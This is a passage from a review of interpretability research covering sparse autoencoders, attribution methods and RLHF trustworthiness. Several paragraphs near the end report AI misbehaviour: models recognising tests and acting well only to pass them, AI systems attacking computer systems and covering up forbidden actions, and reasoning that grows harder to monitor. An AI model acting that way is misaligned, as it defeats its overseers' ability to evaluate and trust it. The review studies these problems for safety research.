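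Images allow tighter control. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one known attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute responded in the right direction. SAEs with more features often did worse on this test.

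### Features close to the cutoff

Much of the instability may come from the rule that decides which features are active. In the earlier three-feature example, an activation of (0.6, 1.7) gives scores of 0.6, 1.7 and 1.72, so the third feature is active. If rewording lowers the first number to 0.5, the scores become 0.5, 1.7 and 1.66. The third feature then falls from 1.72 to zero and the second rises from zero to 1.7, although the activation has moved by only 0.1. Unlike the differences between runs of LIME and SHAP, this instability does not come from random sampling.

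Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature in a TopK SAE stays active when someone paraphrases the text. They tested SAEs for GPT-2 that varied in the total number of features and in *k*, the number allowed to be active at once. Common features were stable, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of the activations, often became inactive. As *k* rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while the total number of features made little difference. Features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

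A higher *k* also improved the reconstruction, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction error would have chosen the less stable SAE. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The same method raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and slightly lowered it on Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that some rare features may correctly represent wording that the paraphrase changed, so the ideal rate isn't 100%.

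The cutoff also affects attribution graphs, which predict how changing one feature would alter features in the next layer. The usual graph treats the set of active features as fixed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one feature changed the next layer's active set in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs from very small Pythia models. Li proposed a "margin graph", which predicts every feature's new score and then reselects the active ones. For one pair, this cut the median error in the predicted features from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

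The margin graph predicted the features better than the usual graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li inserted the predicted features into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The three-feature example helps explain why. When the active feature switches, the decoded activation jumps from (1.03, 1.38) to (0, 1.7), a distance of about 1.1, while the real activation moves only 0.1. In the real model, a change in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that part fixed.

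### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

Bhalla and other members of Lakkaraju's group have tried to make features more stable by changing how they train SAEs. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICLR 2026, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) observed that many SAE features represent trivial details, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. They attributed this to training that treats every token separately. In a sentence about photosynthesis, the topic stays the same while the grammar changes from word to word, so a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should not.

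A Temporal SAE reserves a fifth of its features for high-level information and the rest for low-level information. For each token, training minimises

‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + α · C

The first term asks the high-level features to reconstruct the activation *x* as well as they can alone, and the second asks all the features to do so together. The third is a contrastive loss:

C = −log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

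Here zₜ is the list of high-level features for a token, zₜ₋₁ is the list for the token before it, and *s* is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The sum runs over preceding tokens from every text in the training batch, including the one that actually precedes this token. The full loss adds the same term with the two tokens' roles reversed.

With one other text in the batch, *C* is 0.31 if a token's features match those of its true predecessor and have no similarity to those of the other text. *C* rises to 0.69 if they match both equally, so the SAE can't satisfy the objective with features that never change.

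The researchers trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with two existing designs. A Matryoshka SAE has the same division into two groups but no contrastive loss, and a BatchTopK SAE limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. The table gives results for Gemma. The change scores measure how sharply features vary between neighbouring tokens, so steadier features score lower.

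| Measure | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Change score, all features | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Change score, high-level group | 0.10 | 0.15 | not applicable |
| Change score, low-level group | 0.15 | 0.12 | not applicable |

Training hardly made the features steadier overall. It mainly sorted them, putting steady ones in the high-level group and changeable ones in the low-level group. This sorting was useful because probes that read the Temporal SAE's features were much better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. When the researchers replaced the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens, probe accuracy on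 Pythia fell by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the specific question.

Across 30 features, steering by editing high-level features also gave a better combination of success and coherence than editing other SAEs' features. The comparison was with other SAEs, so it doesn't overturn the group's earlier finding that prompting works better than internal edits.

In a more practical test, Bhalla and colleagues used the features to examine an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the less harmful of two responses. Features for violence and crime were more active in the rejected responses, as expected, but so were features for formal language and quotations. The researchers read the data and found that when one response was harmful and the other merely unhelpful, raters chose the unhelpful one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. The rejected responses were longer and more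 formal, so a model trained on these choices might learn to prefer short, useless answers. The Matryoshka SAE instead highlighted features such as bicycle components. The explanation based on formal language is persuasive, like LIME's discovery of the word "Posting", because the researchers could check it against the data.

Some features stayed active after the text moved on to an unrelated subject. A Temporal SAE processes each activation independently, so the model's activations must still have contained information about the earlier text. That doesn't show that the model was using it. A feature could also remain active throughout a sentence but be inactive when someone rephrases it, so persistence across words doesn't establish stability under rewording.

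### What good scores establish

An SAE that reconstructs activations well should be able to stand in for them without changing the model's predictions much. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned this idea into a guarantee. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and proved that

R(M) ≤ R(SAE) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's average prediction error, and R(SAE) is the error when the model runs on the reconstruction, using only features that were active in an earlier sample. ε is the average difference in error that the reconstruction causes. η is how often a new text uses a feature that was not active in that sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in error. The practical version adds margins for sampling error. The guarantee counts as informative if the right-hand side is lower than the error from guessing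 every token with equal probability.

For Llama-3-8B, guessing has an error of 16.97 bits per token, and the model's own error is about 5.3. With the SAE at layer 30, near the end of the network, the error was 6.2 and the guarantee was 7.9. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no amount of test data would have made the guarantee informative. The model's most likely next token stayed the same less than 1% of the time with the layer 4 reconstruction and 67% of the time with the layer 30 reconstruction, so even the best reconstruction often changed the prediction. The researchers kept only the 64 strongest features at every layer, whether or not the SAE's developers had intended that limit, which may have made some SAEs look worse. The layers differed much less in GPT-2.

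Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call this property faithfulness, but they restrict the term to predictions, which makes it closer to fidelity. Such a guarantee doesn't show that any feature has the right label or plays the role its label suggests.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 in use at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common directions. When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while the others still recovered almost none.

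For real language models, nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. In one restricted version, the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version scored 0.87 for automatic label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It also nearly matched ordinary SAEs in detecting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72). The last test measured whether edits could change one fact without disturbing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

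These directions were less random than that description suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the starting one, so the SAE could learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. In one comparison, the fully random directions still detected concepts as well as ordinary SAEs, with both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

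Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggested that new designs should clearly beat these restricted versions. Their experiments did not include Temporal SAEs, but because the criticism applies to the tests, the equal scores for reconstruction and labelling in the Temporal SAE comparison are weak evidence that its features are meaningful. The probe results are stronger evidence, because the Matryoshka SAE had just as many features that could match a concept by chance and still did worse.

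## How this work bears on interpretability for AI alignment

Sparse autoencoders come from alignment-oriented interpretability, which examines a model's internals to learn whether it has the goals and behaviour its developers intended. Developers want to know, for example, whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. Most of the Harvard group's work concerns explanations with a different aim, such as telling a rejected loan applicant why the decision went against them.

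Much of this research is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this as splitting the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal, for example by changing a part's activity. LIME and SHAP show which inputs affect an output, but not how the model computes it.

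| | Post-hoc explanation | Alignment-oriented interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Accountability to a person affected by a decision | Finding goals or behaviour that the developers didn't intend |
| Access | Often only queries | The model's weights and internal activity |
| What researchers explain | Usually one prediction | Usually a mechanism that works across many inputs |
| Test of success | The explanation is faithful and helps the person judge, contest or change the decision | An edit changes behaviour as predicted, or an audit finds a hidden problem |

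In practice the two overlap. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Part of that work is investigating incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, to learn what the model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its context led to the decision. This is an explanation of one decision after the fact, much like the loan officer's. Anthropic also wants to explain the causes to the public. It would then be accounting for its own product, which is close to the adversarial contexts that Bordt and colleagues described.

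### One prediction, three kinds of attribution

Lakkaraju's group has argued that the two fields are working on versions of the same problem. It made the argument in a position paper, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Building Bridges, Not Walls*. Feature attribution credits an output to parts of the input, data attribution to training examples, and component attribution to parts of the model, such as neurons or layers.

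A very small model shows the parallel. Suppose a lender's network has two internal units. Unit A adds income and savings, and unit B is the part of income above 4. The score is w·A + B. For simplicity, suppose training sets *w* to the average of one number from each of three past borrowers (0.5, 1 and 1.5), so *w* is 1. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3 gets 8 from unit A and 1 from unit B, for a score of 9. The table shows the effect of removing one thing at a time.

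| Kind of attribution | What is removed | New score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Income | 3 | +6 |
| Feature | Savings | 6 | +3 |
| Data | Borrower with 0.5 | 11 | −2 |
| Data | Borrower with 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Data | Borrower with 1.5 | 7 | +2 |
| Component | Unit A | 1 | +8 |
| Component | Unit B | 8 | +1 |

Removal is the simplest of three techniques that the fields share. For training data, researchers retrain the model without a record. For components, they often use causal tracing. They run the model on a normal input, then on a corrupted version, and then on the corrupted version again with a single component's activity restored from the normal run. If the original output returns, researchers attribute it to that component.

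Gradients give an estimate that takes less computation. In the example, a small rise in income increases both units, so the score rises twice as fast as income. Multiplying that slope of 2 by the income of 5 gives 10, but removing income lowers the score by only 6, because unit B stops contributing once income falls below 4. Influence functions similarly use gradients to estimate the effect of a training record without retraining, and attribution patching uses them to estimate the effect of swapping a component's activity without rerunning the model for each component. These estimates can also be wrong, because a slope at one point may not hold further away.

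The remaining technique is to fit a linear model, as LIME does. Datamodels fits one to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data. COAR, which scores a model's components, predicts the effect of removing several of them by adding up their scores.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the three fields share difficulties:

- **Interactions.** If two borrowers have identical records, or two units do the same job, removing either may change little even though removing both would change a lot. Shapley values account for this, but an exact calculation covers every possible set, and for training data each set requires a new model.
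- **Randomness.** Sampling and training both involve chance, so repeated runs can give different attributions.
- **Evaluation.** An attribution can score well on one measure and badly on another, and checking it by actually removing things is often too expensive.

The parallel between techniques is convincing, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally reliable. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that component methods might all approximate the model over some set of changes to its components, as Han and colleagues had shown for eight feature methods. If so, no component method could be best for every purpose either. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledged that SAEs don't fit their three techniques.

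Lakkaraju's group recommended using the three kinds of attribution together. For example, feature attribution might show no reliance on a sensitive feature, while component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns. That would be a good reason to investigate further, but not proof of bias, because a model can encode information without using it.

### Whether the earlier lessons carry over

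The failures of LIME and SHAP could be a warning for research on model internals. Like LIME and SHAP explanations, explanations of internals are approximations that researchers judge partly by whether they look sensible.

Many of these explanations are approximations, which can still be useful if someone can check them. SAEs, for example, lose part of the activation they reconstruct. A more recent tool, the J++ lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe it in *Circuits Updates* (October 2026). To build it, the researchers average gradients over many positions in many texts and combine the results into one linear map for each layer. As with SmoothGrad, the result depends on which inputs go into the average. In early tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

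Researchers have sometimes judged explanations by whether they seem right to people. Lundberg and Lee, for example, supported SHAP partly with user studies in which its values agreed better with human intuition than those of earlier methods. The risk of accepting a plausible but wrong explanation is greater when the explanation is fluent prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader.

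Besides noting that the descriptions were plausible, the researchers measured how informative they were and found that they became more informative during training. When descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so, the researchers looked for confirmation with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents outperformed the baselines. These tests provide much better evidence than a study of users' intuitions.

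Alignment researchers have had failures of their own. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, explains why the team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, comparing designs by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. It later concluded that it would have learned faster from tasks with a measurable practical result. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team warns that researchers can easily fool themselves, and recommends choosing tasks on which success would be real evidence of progress towards safety.

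Others in the field share some of these doubts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argued that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements before many of their benefits can be realised. The group came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying quickly but that people in the field were used to scepticism and even dismissal.

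One commenter on the post by Nanda's team objected that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific breakthroughs. Another, a longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the disappointing results were foreseeable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between researchers who start from measurable safety problems and those who still want a full understanding of neural networks.

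### What experiments on internals add

Alignment researchers can reply that access to a model's internals permits causal experiments that aren't possible with LIME. Sarpong and Commey support part of this reply, writing that most attribution methods measure associations relative to chosen reference data, and that the results are causal only under assumptions that are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied. Using LIME does involve a kind of experiment, since it changes inputs and runs the model again, but this shows only how the whole system responds to each altered record.

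This limitation allowed the two-part classifier to deceive LIME. An auditor with access to the classifier's internals could force the detector to label every record as real. The biased part would then classify LIME's copies, and race would again rank first in the explanation.

Anthropic's researchers did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an experiment that Nanda's team cites as a model for its new approach. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Someone who looked only at the original scores could have concluded that the model was aligned.

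The experiment was harder to interpret than the classifier would be, because the classifier has a separate detector that an auditor could switch off, whereas the steering vector only partly removed the model's recognition of tests. An edit can also cause behaviour that the unedited model would never show, so 8% isn't an exact estimate of how often the model misbehaves outside tests. Experiments with SAE features have the same limitation. Still, editing a model tests an explanation in a way that finding it convincing does not, because researchers have to predict what will happen and the result can prove them wrong.

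Researchers can also plant a behaviour and check whether an auditor finds it, much as Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose bias they knew. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this using individual neurons, which can be used without extra training or labelled examples. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given additional training. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for removing hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

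The earlier lessons are therefore a reason to test explanations of internals more strictly, but not to go back to methods that use only inputs and outputs. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reported that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The group's experiments on thinking drafts had already shown that a model's answer may not follow from its written reasoning. If models write out less of their reasoning, developers will depend more on examining their internals, even with imperfect tools.

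### How preference training changed trustworthiness

The group has also studied alignment training. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more trustworthy. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses. Then they applied a standard method, either PPO, which uses a separate model to score responses, or DPO, which learns directly from the pairs.

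| Aspect | Test | Average change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising 983 described actions as wrong | 31% improvement |
| Toxicity | Toxicity of the worst of five continuations | Negligible |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked the model to protect | 12% more leakage |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% lower |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | 150% higher |

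These are relative changes. In the ethics test, for example, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Imitating the chosen responses accounted for most of the harm to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping, while PPO or DPO accounted for most of the privacy leakage.

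Li and colleagues suggested that the training had made the models more inclined to agree with users. This could explain the rise in stereotyping, because the test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, and "yes" was the wrong answer. It could also explain the improvement in ethics, because that test asked whether an action was against human morality, and every action in it was wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer. The ethics test would have been fairer if it had included harmless actions.

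The models are also small and old. The researchers expected similar results from larger models because earlier research had not found them inherently more trustworthy. That is weak evidence about current models, whose developers may use different data. The researchers note that some developers had already added safety labels or rules. Still, the experiment shows that training on general preferences can improve one aspect of a model's behaviour while making others worse.

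To find out which examples were responsible, the researchers adapted a form of data attribution based on influence functions. The influence of a training example *z* on a test example *z′* is

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here *L* is the model's error, ∇L is its slope with respect to the model's weights, and *H* describes how that slope changes. For a model with a single weight, slopes of 2 and 3 and an *H* of 6 give −1, so emphasizing *z* more in training would reduce the error on *z′*. Language models have billions of weights, so the researchers used an approximation.

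The researchers then picked out training examples that they expected to be harmful and reported that the scores mostly matched human intuition. This tests plausibility, which the group's other work had shown to be unreliable. The overall scores also agreed with the changes in the benchmarks, which is somewhat better evidence. Removing the high-scoring examples and retraining the model would be a more direct test.

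Apollo Research's later paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The method would not have covered the main cause of the increase in stereotyping, because that cause was in the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning began.

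### How far each field uses the other's results

Lakkaraju's group draws heavily on alignment research, and its papers on SAEs and RLHF build on that field's methods and data. Zhang and colleagues cite Nanda's attribution patching and Conmy and colleagues' automated method for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's early work on SAEs and the work by Grosse and colleagues that extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Lakkaraju's website lists a talk at an AI alignment workshop in October 2024, but the research questions it sets out concern human decisions, bias, robustness and privacy, not unintended goals.

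There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. The clearest case is OpenAI's system card for o1, which highlighted the group's study of chains of thought. Sawant and Krejčí discuss the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP, including that biased models can mislead them and that users may trust them too much, but only as background to mechanistic interpretability. Their review excludes classical machine-learning models and methods that only perturb a black box, so it leaves out most of the group's earlier experiments. Nanda's team drew on its own experiments to explain what had gone wrong with its research on SAEs, and reached much the same conclusion as the Harvard group had about feature attribution, that a good score means little until researchers know what it measures.
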